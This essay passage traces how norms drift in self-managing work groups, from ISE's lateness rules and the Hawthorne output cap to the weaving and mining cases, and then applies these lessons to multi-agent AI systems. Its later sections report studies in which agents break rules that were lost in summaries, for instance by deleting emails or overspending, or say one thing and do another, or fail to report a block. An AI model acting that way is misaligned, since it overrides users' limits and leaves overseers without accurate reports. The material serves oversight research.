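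In the third phase the teams turned their norms into written rules, most clearly on lateness. Being on time had started as part of a general commitment to one's teammates. Then one team told its latecomers that anyone who was late a third time and did nothing to correct it would be gone. Later, a team counted each arrival more than five minutes late as an "occurrence", and four occurrences in a month led to a written warning in the member's company file. A shorter delay was a "tardy", and seven tardies made one occurrence. A single mother came into conflict with her team over lateness because she had trouble getting to work by seven when a child was ill.

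Barker used the term concertive control, which Phillip Tompkins and George Cheney had coined in the 1980s, for the control that group members exercise over one another through norms they built themselves. One worker said that under the old system he could chat with his neighbour whenever the boss was away, but now "the whole team is observing what I'm doing". The sociologist Max Weber had compared bureaucratic rules to an iron cage, and Barker's title means that the cage became tighter after the bureaucrats left. Workers can resent a supervisor's rule and get around it together, but it is much harder for them to get around a rule that they helped to write and that everyone near them enforces.

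### In what sense this was drift

Productivity and profits rose during these years. If management intended to get more boards out on time with fewer managers, the teams did what it wanted and there was no drift. No team decided to abandon the vision statement. The members could have defended each step towards the lateness scale by pointing to the responsibility that management asked of them in the statement.

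This counts as drift only if we take the rest of the statement seriously. Management had removed supervisors and rules so that people would use their own judgment. Within about four years, the teams had rebuilt a system of rules, in which they handled lateness with a chart of minutes and warnings instead of considering why somebody was late. *The Discipline of Teamwork* also describes pressure on team members to give more of their time and energy, which harmed their autonomy and personal lives.

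Managers could not have learned any of this from output figures. The rules were no secret inside the teams, but a manager who watched shipments and profits had no reason to look for them. The online shop would have the same problem if its payment agents began rejecting every change that carried some risk. Faults would fall, and the people running the shop might not learn for months that necessary changes had stopped too.

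Management could have kept the power to punish. Teams might still have set their own expectations about lateness, but someone outside the team would have had to approve any warning or dismissal, and the single mother could have appealed to that person. It might also have helped if every team rule had expired on a set date unless the members renewed it, because newcomers would have had a say. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, a team that cannot discipline its members depends on outsiders again, which the company had wanted to avoid.

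A simpler explanation than Barker's is that ISE was growing, and growing companies tend to write more rules whether or not they have teams. The study doesn't compare ISE with a similar firm that grew under ordinary supervision, so it can't separate the effect of self-management from the effect of size. Its evidence on the order of events is stronger, because Barker was there for much of what happened and didn't have to rely on people's memories years later.

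### The bank wiring room

Peer pressure had the opposite effect at the Hawthorne Works, Western Electric's factory near Chicago. In November 1931 researchers moved nine wiremen, three soldermen and two inspectors into a separate room, where the 14 men assembled banks of terminals for telephone exchanges. An observer sat with them until May 1932, when the company ran short of work. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson published the results in *Management and the Worker* (1939).

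Management paid the men as a group. The company credited the department with a fixed sum for every finished unit and divided the total among the men according to their hourly rates and hours worked. If one man worked faster, everybody earned slightly more, so management expected the men to urge the slow ones on.

The men had settled on a different standard. A proper day's work for a wireman was two finished units, or 6,600 connections. The company's target was 7,312, so the norm came to

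6,600 ÷ 7,312 ≈ 90%

of what management wanted. A wireman who was close to 6,600 in the afternoon slowed down or stopped. The others called a man who went well above the norm a "rate-buster" and one who fell well below it a "chiseler". They also practised "binging", a hard punch on the upper arm, which they treated partly as a game. Nobody was supposed to tell a supervisor anything that could harm a colleague.

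The men also distorted their output records. After a good day, a man might report less than he had done and save the difference for a bad day. The men also claimed extra time for stoppages that were not their fault. Their reported output was therefore steadier than their real output, which made the department look reliable. Their immediate supervisor knew a good deal about this and let it continue, so the information did not reach higher management. Nobody had observed the men before the norm existed, so its age is unclear. The study therefore documents a gap between what management intended and what the men did, but only suggests that their behaviour had drifted.

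When the researchers asked about the limit, the men said higher output would lead the company to cut the piece rate or lay people off. None of them had experienced a rate cut, and company policy was to leave a rate alone unless the manufacturing process changed. But workers all around them were losing their jobs in the Depression, so it was reasonable to make the available work last.

A guarantee about rates and jobs might have prevented the norm if the men had believed it, but the company's existing policy on rates made no difference. An independent daily count of connections would have exposed the smoothing, but the men could still have kept to the limit openly.

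People in the Hawthorne wiring room and at ISE worked within sight of one another, depended on one another's effort and punished those who broke the group's norm. That norm demanded more effort at ISE but capped it at Hawthorne. The difference may have come from what members expected management to do with the extra output. The ISE workers believed that their small company's survival depended on their deliveries, while the wiremen expected to suffer for producing more. Two cases sixty years apart can't settle why the norms differed, but they show that an overseer can't predict from the payment formula alone whether a group's norms will raise or limit effort.

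### The weaving groups, sixteen years later

Group working in Ahmedabad depended on many conditions at once, which *No Labour, No Meal* (Hänsel, 2025) reconstructs from Rice's unpublished field notes. The first trial used 48 automatic looms. Each group had its own weavers and maintenance men, graded from A for the leader to E for an unskilled newcomer. Rice cut the shift to seven hours with three fixed breaks. He also arranged permanent passes for group members, because a group could not work smoothly if substitutes kept replacing its members.

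By December 1953, nine months after the first trial started, some B-grade weavers had gone back to an older pattern of working. Their looms stood idle for longer than others, which reduced their bonus, and they thought it unfair to share what was left. One worker told Rice he was "all for brotherhood" unless another group paid slightly more.

Eric Miller, Rice's colleague at the Tavistock Institute, followed the groups until 1970, with data from four weaving sites. According to Junge's *From Ahmedabad to TCBL*, performance rose at all four after the reorganisation, and all but one still showed the improvement in the 1970s. The only site that kept both the original organisation and the improved performance had a steady market for the same type of cloth. At another site, the way the company had introduced the groups led to less cooperation, and the weavers identified less with their group.

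Trist summarises the same follow-up differently. In his account, the automatic sheds kept the group method and their high performance, while the non-automatic sheds gradually returned to conventional working. The company had not kept up the training. New middle managers knew little about how the groups had started, and senior managers were busy with marketing and new lines of business.

The two summaries are compatible if some sheds gave up the group method but kept the gains. That would weaken the sociotechnical researchers' case and support Kelly's argument about pay, since the new pay scheme could have outlasted the groups. Miller thought the size of the effect depended on how well a site had performed before.

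Nobody at the company seems to have decided to end group working in the non-automatic sheds. The performance records kept throughout these years could have shown a decline in efficiency, but not whether workers still swapped tasks. A manager who had never heard of the scheme could not have noticed its absence. Someone permanently assigned to train newcomers and brief new managers might have kept the groups going, though the job would have been dull and easy to cut in a bad year.

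In the surviving system, grade C was for workers who had some skill but were not yet fully qualified. In the plan for the automatic shed, B workers earned an average of 132 rupees a month and C workers 90. Miller also found that hardly anyone moved from C to B over the years, and that some C workers did the same work as Bs for about two thirds of the pay. Most complaints about the group system were about this. Hänsel concludes that the intermediate grade had entrenched an unequal wage system.

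Here the conditions had stayed the same, but people had come to use them differently. A step towards promotion had become a cheaper category of labour. The workers knew this, but the company did not fix it for up to sixteen years, perhaps because it saved money and the cloth was as good as before. A rule giving B pay to anyone who did B work for six months would have fixed the problem.

### How British miners lost their groups

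In the East Midlands, coal groups managed themselves on a flat day wage, but Trist writes that the conventional system was back within a year or two. The union had negotiated special pay, region by region, for men who operated the new equipment. This broke the unity of the groups at the coal face, and new bonuses for various classes of worker weakened it further.

The pay deals seem enough to explain the drift, though Trist partly blames unconscious envy of the innovators, an idea from psychoanalysis. Higher pay for operating a machine gave the operator a reason to stay on it and the others a reason to resent him. The union and the coal board could cause this just by treating pay as a separate subject, without opposing self-management.

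Officials apparently did treat it that way. Hugh Murray, a colleague of Trist's, later searched the archives and found quite a few composite agreements from the mid-1950s in various British coalfields. The people who signed them regarded them as wage settlements and did not realise that they might affect how the men organised their work. If so, nobody would have thought to protect that organisation in the next round of wage talks. A clause making any pay change conditional on a review of its effects on the work groups might have saved some of them.

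Allsop and Wray describe a much longer resistance in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*. They distinguish group work in the mines from modern "teamwork" by who holds the power. Managers introduce modern teams and can abolish them, whereas miners defined the social relations of their work themselves, had a lot of control over how they did it, and were strongly committed to their groups. When a coal face was exhausted, a good team could expect a new contract together, while men without a group fell back on a minimum wage.

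Management repeatedly tried to gain control of the work. A national agreement in 1966 replaced locally negotiated piece rates with a standard day wage for work on mechanised faces. It also gave the deputies, who had previously been responsible only for health and safety, more responsibility for production and for placing the men. A later incentive scheme brought back bonuses. Face teams received a full bonus based on their own output, and other workers received a fraction of the colliery's average. The groups survived both pay changes and new machinery.

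The independent work groups did not survive full automation. Computer systems began to report from underground how each machine at the face was running, so managers could see the work without going there or asking the men. For decades the groups had kept their independence because the coal face was dark, far away and hard to supervise, a condition nobody had deliberately set. Management had known all along that the groups did not work as it wished, but could do little about it until it had this information.

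The miners' behaviour stayed much the same while management's intentions changed, and management ended their autonomy on purpose, so the miners did not drift by the definition used here. The case is useful because their groups survived the kind of pay changes that quickly destroyed the groups in the East Midlands. The East Midlands groups were new, and an area manager had designed them around a new method of mining. The groups that survived had grown out of the miners' own customs, which may have helped them last.

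The evidence is mixed, though. In the late 1960s Murray studied mines with very advanced equipment and found little cohesion in the work teams. Management sent specialists to fill gaps all over the mine, absence was high, and attempts to teach the men several skills mostly failed. Either the groups had already lost their autonomy at the most modern faces, or they were never as widespread as people remember.

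### Why Rushton did not spread

Rushton is a coal mine in Pennsylvania. In 1973 the presidents of the company and the United Mine Workers agreed to an 18-month trial of self-managing crews in one section of the mine. Trist was on the outside research team that helped design the trial. Goodman independently evaluated the trial and describes its design in *Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (1980).

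The crew took over responsibility for daily production, while the foreman kept responsibility for safety, much as the Durham deputies had. Two support workers joined the usual six production men, and everyone was to learn the others' jobs. All received the top rate of pay because they shared responsibility for production and the equipment. They tried to settle grievances within the section before taking them to a joint committee of five union members and three managers. The agreement had no formula for sharing any financial gains, except that the company would recover its costs first and labour and management would then divide the rest.

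Inside the section, the crew did roughly what the designers had hoped. Goodman found slight improvements in productivity over three years, along with better attitudes, skills and safety practices. Trist is much more enthusiastic, calling the results comparable to the earlier British ones. Goodman's estimate is safer to use because Trist had helped run the project.

The trouble came from miners outside the experimental section, who worked under the old terms and resented its privileges. It became acute when management opened a second section. Experienced miners had applied for places in it but withdrew at the last moment to stay with a foreman they liked. Some of the places went to inexperienced recruits, who then received the top rate. This broke no seniority rule, but it split the union, and the attempt to extend the scheme to the whole mine failed.

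Neither the joint committee nor the researchers had foreseen the problem. They had set conditions for one section and watched it closely, while the decisive reaction grew among people outside the experiment. Tying the top rate to tested skills, so that any miner could earn it in any section, would have removed the most obvious grievance. Sharing the gains across the whole mine might have done the same, although slight gains would have given each person little.

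Trist concludes that running the project as an experiment helped to stop the scheme from spreading. To get support, the team had to keep one section apart from the others. This let them measure the effect of self-management, but it also created a privileged minority. Goodman advised later projects to win commitment at every level of the company and the union before designing anything, and to allow five to ten years for gradual change.

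### How common is drift?

Goodman also looked for similar projects that were at least five years old. These reorganised work in many different ways, but all gave workers more control over several aspects of their work. At least 75% were no longer functioning, and none of those in unionised workplaces had survived.

Several of the reasons Goodman lists would have been familiar in Ahmedabad. The manager who had sponsored the project left. Later workers did not get the thorough training the first ones had received. Many projects had no good way of finding out whether people were still working in the new way. Workers liked having responsibility at first, but it lost some of its appeal over time, and projects that offered no lasting financial reward did badly.

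The 75% is not a rate of drift, because it includes projects that were cancelled rather than drifted. It also leaves out projects that kept their name and their teams while behaviour inside them changed, as at ISE. Many of these schemes were experiments and may have been more fragile than an arrangement that a company adopts for its own reasons.

Case studies are even less suited to estimating how common drift is, because researchers and editors prefer groups that developed in unexpected ways. Suppose 100 companies each set up a self-managing team, and 10 of the teams drift badly. If researchers write up five of those 10 and only one of the other 90, readers will find drift in five of the six case studies, or 83%, when the true rate is 10%.

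Short studies, by contrast, understate drift. A researcher who spent only the first six months of the new system at ISE would have described enthusiastic teams talking through their values, because the rules about minutes came years later. Some drift is visible only to someone who sits in the room, as the observer at Hawthorne did. Most companies have never let anyone do that, so nobody knows how many of them have a norm like Hawthorne's 6,600 connections.

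A better estimate needs workplaces chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. In a randomised trial that began in 2008, Indian weaving firms adopted ordinary management practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and keeping track of stock. By 2017 their plants had dropped about half of these practices, often after the manager responsible for them had left.

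## How AI agents differ from workers in a group

Work groups regulated themselves partly because of circumstances that nobody had to design. The Durham miners and the ISE assemblers needed their wages, knew their colleagues, and could lose their place in the team or give it up. Agents start with none of this, so any substitute has to come from their training or from the text an overseer gives them.

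### Six causes of self-regulation

A shared pay note gave each miner a reason to help the whole team. Economists study a similar situation with the public goods game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had agents play a four-player version. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to all four players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. A free-rider who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

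People in an earlier experiment started by contributing about half their tokens and gave 0.91 tokens less each round. Teo's agents gave about the same every round, or slightly more. Even when Teo announced the last round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at almost every setting. The agents seem to have contributed because the game resembled other cooperative situations, without working out how much they would earn. However, Teo used small models from the older Qwen 2.5 family. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering become free-riders in such games. Shared pay may therefore have little effect on one model and lead another to shirk.

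Agents also lack a stake in the job. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that the planner, executor and reviewer in a coding team have different functions but no objectives of their own. The agents in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), an experiment with an AI consultancy and an AI software team, also work towards a common goal. Unlike the Hawthorne wiremen, who held back output to protect their jobs, agents defined this way have no jobs to protect. They also have no reason of their own to care whether the payment software still works next year.

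Promising AI agents a reward does not reliably improve their work. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models hard science and engineering questions, and either offered them a thousand or a trillion dollars or threatened to punch them or report them to HR. Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. However, the promises were empty, and the models are now old.

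Some imaginary stakes change what agents choose. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies of agents, typically eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. In one test, an agent with no record of earlier rounds divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Among models that favored their own group, the group name alone made a difference of about 6 points. The difference fell to about 2 when the agent could keep points for itself, even though the points bought nothing.

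A miner learned his second and third jobs at the coal face, whereas an agent arrives with most of its skills. But agents are much worse than people at using what their colleagues know. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of four agents discuss problems freely and then vote. On standard AI benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1% below their best member, and telling them who the expert was did not close the gap. The agents looked for a compromise instead of deferring to the expert. Human teams in older studies usually matched the expert once they knew who it was, and the Durham team sent its most experienced men to the crucial jobs when the roof was bad. The agents' habit of compromising did mean that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

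Workers' long memory of their colleagues is the trait with the closest counterpart in AI agents, but the agents' version is kept in a file. In Chen's study, each agent saw a log of who had given what to whom. If the log showed groups favouring themselves, the agent usually favoured its own group too. If it showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost disappeared. If it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models in the study did the same. No manager could replace what a miner remembered about his colleagues, but an overseer, or anyone else with access to the log, can replace an agent's record of its colleagues by editing it.

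Without such a record, agents may hardly influence one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with more than two million registered agents. Agents barely changed what they posted in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and no lasting leaders emerged. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. They measured the content of posts, so they could have missed effects on what agents did elsewhere.

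Fear of exclusion kept temporary workers at ISE compliant. Chen wrote scripts in which two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. The agent's stated attachment to the group turned negative on every model, and on 13 of the 15 it then kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points for itself. Having the rest of the group publicly reprimand the offenders restored the attachment better than an apology did. These agents withdrew after exclusion, the opposite of what an overseer would want. These results don't show whether the threat of exclusion would make an agent comply beforehand.

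Workers can also refuse or leave, but an agent can leave only if someone builds an exit. When Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups, agents on eight of the 15 models accepted none of them. But after their own group mistreated them, at least 92% of agents on 14 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. Most working systems have no exit, so the overseer loses the warning that resignations give a manager. Agents can refuse, but their refusals seem to come from training, not bargaining power. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but showed hardly any favouritism towards its own, even after a history in which everyone had favoured their own side.

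### What makes agents easier to steer

Nobody could run the Rushton mine again with different pay terms, but Chen could rerun agents by giving each one several alternative continuations of the same history and comparing what it did in each. A program then replayed every society from its log and confirmed that each planned prompt had been sent exactly once.

Such tests are also cheap. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, compared two team designs that differed only in whether a manager agent could send work back for revision. The 86 runs took about six hours and cost about $48. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a formal scheme for such comparisons, in which any set of roles can be combined with any procedure for working together. The scheme doesn't show which combinations work well, but an overseer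 with a few hundred dollars could try several designs for the payment team before choosing one.

Complete logs help less than they might seem to, because agents' actions can differ from what they write. In one of Chen's tests, another group persecuted the agent's group, and a neutral third group was available. No agents running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said they would leave their group, but all of them took a paid exit when Chen offered it. An overseer should therefore give more weight to records of actions than to agents' messages about their intentions.

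Reruns can also falsely reassure testers, who have to vary the history an agent sees as well as repeat the run. GPT-6 Astra divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live games, so more games of the same kind would have suggested that it does not take sides. But it had opened every game with an even split, so the record it then saw was even. When Chen gave it an invented record of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points.

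### What makes them harder to steer

At ISE, a shared value took years to become a chart of minutes and warnings, so a manager who visited the teams once a month could have seen the rules forming. In Chen's societies, two of the models showed nearly their full favouritism after two rounds of play. Agents that finish a step in seconds could adopt a norm and act on it thousands of times between weekly samples.

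Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake. Teo had agents play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's answers reflected several levels of reasoning, while copies of one model clustered on one or two numbers, and the largest model answered 44.44 almost every time. Making the output more random widened the cluster but didn't produce other ways of reasoning. Mixing models and settings raised the relative spread of answers from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. These results give some experimental support to Törnberg's worry about agreement among copies.

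Minimal critical specification also relies on workers to know which parts of an instruction matter, and agents sometimes misjudge this. Meincke and colleagues tried a prompt that began with an email saying the model would be shut down if it failed. Some models' accuracy dropped sharply because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. A payment agent that reads customer complaints alongside its task could make the same mistake.

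Small changes in wording can affect AI agents as much as a change of policy. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. On nine stronger models, the effect appeared under all four wordings, though its size still varied. Better models may reduce this problem, but an overseer who rephrases a rule has to test it again, which few managers would think to do with people.

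### Does organisation theory apply to agents?

Schneier and Sanders (2026) make the most confident claim in *AI & Humans*, writing that groups of agents develop human-like dynamics and that old lessons about delegation and sharing information apply to them. They suggest that this is because developers train models on human feedback. Their main example is Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents. But they report that the amount of computing explained 80% of the differences in performance, which leaves limited room for good management to improve results. They also recall that early chatbots seemed to do better when users offered a tip, but the test by Meincke and colleagues did not support this.

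Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that agents cannot simply adopt the structure of a human organisation, because they have biases of their own and are unreliable stand-ins for human behaviour and values. Agents can also share one long-term memory, which has no exact human equivalent and could make it cheaper to add more of them. The paper recommends that engineers adapt the habits of organisations that rarely fail, such as constant attention to possible errors. It supports this proposal with reasoning but did not test it in an experiment. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) instead compares groups of agents to networks of computers that have to coordinate their work.

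Experimental support for organisation theory is mixed. The most favourable result comes from *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026), in which up to 50 agents fought simulated wildfires in 25 missions. Some managers divided parallel work, such as searching different areas. Others put work in order, so that drones found the fire before helicopters brought in the crews. Teams that people had designed on these principles scored 64% higher on average than four existing systems. The systems also differed in other ways, so the principles may not explain the whole gap.

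In an experiment by Agachan and colleagues, teams of five agents wrote reports on 43 laptops. Organisation theory predicts that a manager's authority to demand revisions makes the writing clearer, but reports from teams without that authority were slightly clearer and more useful (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness). The difference is small, and the judges were five language models. The first drafts were much alike, but the final reports from teams with the authority contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The agents revised their work even though they would have faced no penalty for ignoring the manager. The authority increased computing use by about half and did not improve the reports.

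Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) also found in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* that flat teams beat hierarchical ones by about 5 percentage points on questions of common sense and social judgment. But the flat teams voted, while a leader decided for the hierarchical teams, so voting may explain the gain. The wildfire managers, by contrast, assigned tasks and set their order. Agents seem to benefit more from that kind of management than from a superior who comments on their drafts.

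### Can an AI system belong to an autonomous team?

*Team autonomy and digital transformation* (Ravn, Moe and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of an autonomous team to "responsible autonomy", in which a team accepts responsibility for a whole cycle of work, its members recognise that they depend on one another, and it regulates itself. The paper cites an estimate that a human team needs years to learn to work without managers. A group of agents can start regulating its work at once, but it is harder to imagine the group accepting responsibility, because agents lose nothing when they send a refund twice, while the Durham miners lost earnings when they lost a cut.

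At an online panel in June 2026, sociotechnical practitioners voted unanimously to admit an AI notetaker as a member (Neumann, 2026, in *Diagnostic*). The notetaker joined late, so it had no record of its own admission. One speaker complained that "the technology was really managing the humans" and missed the old commitment to letting workers decide how to use a tool. One meeting proves little, but it shows how a system can take part in a group's work without having a record of the terms on which the group admitted it. For oversight, it is safer to hold the owner responsible for a group of agents than to treat the group as a team responsible for itself.

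Several of Albert Cherns's design principles still apply to such a group, though some of them rest on motives that agents may not have.

| Principle | For AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specify only what is essential | Carried over with changes | Agents can work out methods, but the essentials need tested wording |
| Correct deviations near their source | Carried over with changes | Agents can repair their own work, but revising on a manager's orders made reports slightly worse |
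| Draw group boundaries around connected tasks | Carried over | It worked in simulated wildfires, though not yet in a test that isolates it |
| Give members several skills | Carried over with changes | Any copy can fill many roles, but copies share errors |
| Keep revising the design | Carried over | New models and new wording change behaviour, and reruns are cheap |
| Let members help design their work | Unsupported | Its purpose is to win workers' commitment, and in the wildfire tests people designed better teams than language models did |
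| Match authority with responsibility | Unsupported | Agents can hold permissions but have nothing of their own to lose |
| Make pay support the group's purpose | Unsupported | Promised rewards did not reliably improve work, and some models free-ride |

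## Setting goals and written rules

Goals and written rules are the cheapest conditions to set, since the overseer only has to write them down. They also depend heavily on how agents interpret them. Suppose the online shop gives its payment team this instruction:

> Cut failed payments from 4% to 2% of orders by the end of the month. Never retry a charge unless the bank has confirmed that the first attempt failed.

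The first sentence sets a target and the second a safety limit, and the two can conflict. Sometimes the bank's reply doesn't arrive in time, and the shop's software records a failure even though the customer may have paid. If the agents retried all of these charges, the failure rate would fall quickly, but some customers would pay twice.

### What the overseer writes

The instruction doesn't specify whether a missing reply counts as a failed payment, so an agent could reach the target just by changing how the shop counts missing replies.

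Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, measured how much the wording of a goal matters. They had four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, manage a simulated share portfolio. Each agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those of an undisturbed run of the same model. If the undisturbed agent put 80% of its budget into shares that served its goal and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

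When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding a few emphatic words nearly eliminated the drift, but the new prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed it to ignore emissions completely. A shop that copied this wording for its target would tell its agents to ignore the safety limit.

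Filling a gap in an instruction is safer than wording it more forcefully. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models and found agents that stated the right goal but didn't fully act on it. The transcripts suggested that the prompt was ambiguous. When the prompt specified that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently, but most other models changed little. The payment team's instruction needs a similar clarification about missing replies.

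### What the lead agent passes on

A lead agent now divides the work. It might ask one agent to find out why payments fail, another to rewrite the retry code and a third to test it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal assistants, explains that only a prompt links the lead agent to each subagent. The subagent interprets the prompt in its own context and returns the result without the reasoning. According to *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the lead agent may forward the task unchanged, or it may leave out context or rephrase the intent. An agent that receives "make the retry code recover more failed payments" has been given the target in a new form, but it has no way of knowing that the limit exists. Ethical limits can disappear in the same way.

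A handoff can also mention a limit without making clear that it is binding. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a first agent correctly identified a requirement that had to be met before anyone could act. The researchers then varied only the handoff that the next agent received. When the handoff compressed the first agent's findings or worked them into a plan, the requirement repeatedly became a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and set aside. On the payment team, "do not release until the bank's confirmation is connected" might become "retry code ready, bank confirmation still to be connected", which reads like a note about unfinished work.

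Information also gets lost when agents report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead agent that sent another agent to the World Bank's website for growth figures. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the page, but the second agent didn't report this, and the lead agent kept sending requests that hit the same block. Similarly, if a payment agent discovered that one bank never confirms failures and didn't report it, the lead agent might assume the limit was working.

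### What summaries leave out

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run approaches that limit, the software has a model summarise the work so far and continues the run from that summary. This step is called compaction.

Summaries keep targets much better than limits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked whether 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. At these rates, the shop's target would survive its first summary about 94% of the time and its safety limit about 63% of the time. An agent can often work out from its own files what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only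 in the conversation.

Losses also build up over repeated summaries. In a second test by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93. About 36% of the rules therefore remained after ten summaries, compared with about 3% if every summary had lost rules at the first one's rate (0.69 to the tenth power). The gap is probably because models differ so much. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, although the software had explicitly asked both to keep constraints.

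An overseer who watched only the results could easily miss this, because the scores of the two models with the largest context windows hardly changed with how often the software summarised their work. Losing the rules did not start the cheating in these runs, since the cheating began before the first summary.

Other experiments do link rule-breaking to the loss of the rule from the agent's context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when a scripted user said something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. The summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those 30.

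In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a $100 spending limit and later asked them to do what the rule forbade. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After one summary, they broke it 30% of the time. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for house rules, a category that includes the shop's limit on retries. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, which models tend to respect without being told.

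The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted. GLM-5.1 broke house rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A shop that has tested whether each payment agent obeys the rules therefore still has to test the summariser. *Governance Decay* used very short summaries and deliberately tempting requests, so ordinary work should produce fewer violations. With summaries of up to 300 words, the violation rate was 7%.

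Summaries don't explain every failure in a long run. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the context window filling up.

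### Drift taken over from other agents

An agent that joins the payment team mid-month starts from other agents' work. If those agents have been retrying unconfirmed charges, the record it reads contains many examples of agents breaking the limit.

Menon and colleagues tested this kind of takeover. Newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B hardly drifted over 30 quarters when pressured to abandon the profit goal. The researchers then gave each model the record of 30 quarters in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the new model continue for ten more. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

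Arike and colleagues had already looked for the cause by having agents pursue a temporary goal and then switch back to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to the original goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length mostly reduced the drift, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When the researchers instead filled the record with nonsense replies, the agents increasingly copied them. This suggests that agents continue whatever pattern of behaviour they see, though the statistical support was weak.

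The takeover problem was smaller in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. Only Qwen3 kept a noticeable amount of the drift it inherited. But the agents' assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and they were under pressure to put the sickest first instead. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front would get a worse drift score, so a low score is good only if the assigned goal is good.

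An overseer can create the same conflict by changing the goal partway through. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Developers have since released several newer generations, so the ranking is out of date, but a team can still include an old model, and newer models can pick up its habits. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift emerges from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after much wasted work.

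### Can a prompt turn agents into a team?

Even if every agent receives the goal intact, they may not pursue it together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a prompt can change that. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. If all ten name 27, the total is 270, and if all name 28, it is 280, so they can reach a target of 273 only if they don't all name the same number.

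Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

To see whether the agents formed a group in more than name, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several sources provide only together. A staircase light with a switch on each floor is an example. One switch's position tells you nothing about whether the light is on, but the two positions together tell you for certain. One of Riedl's tests is

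S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

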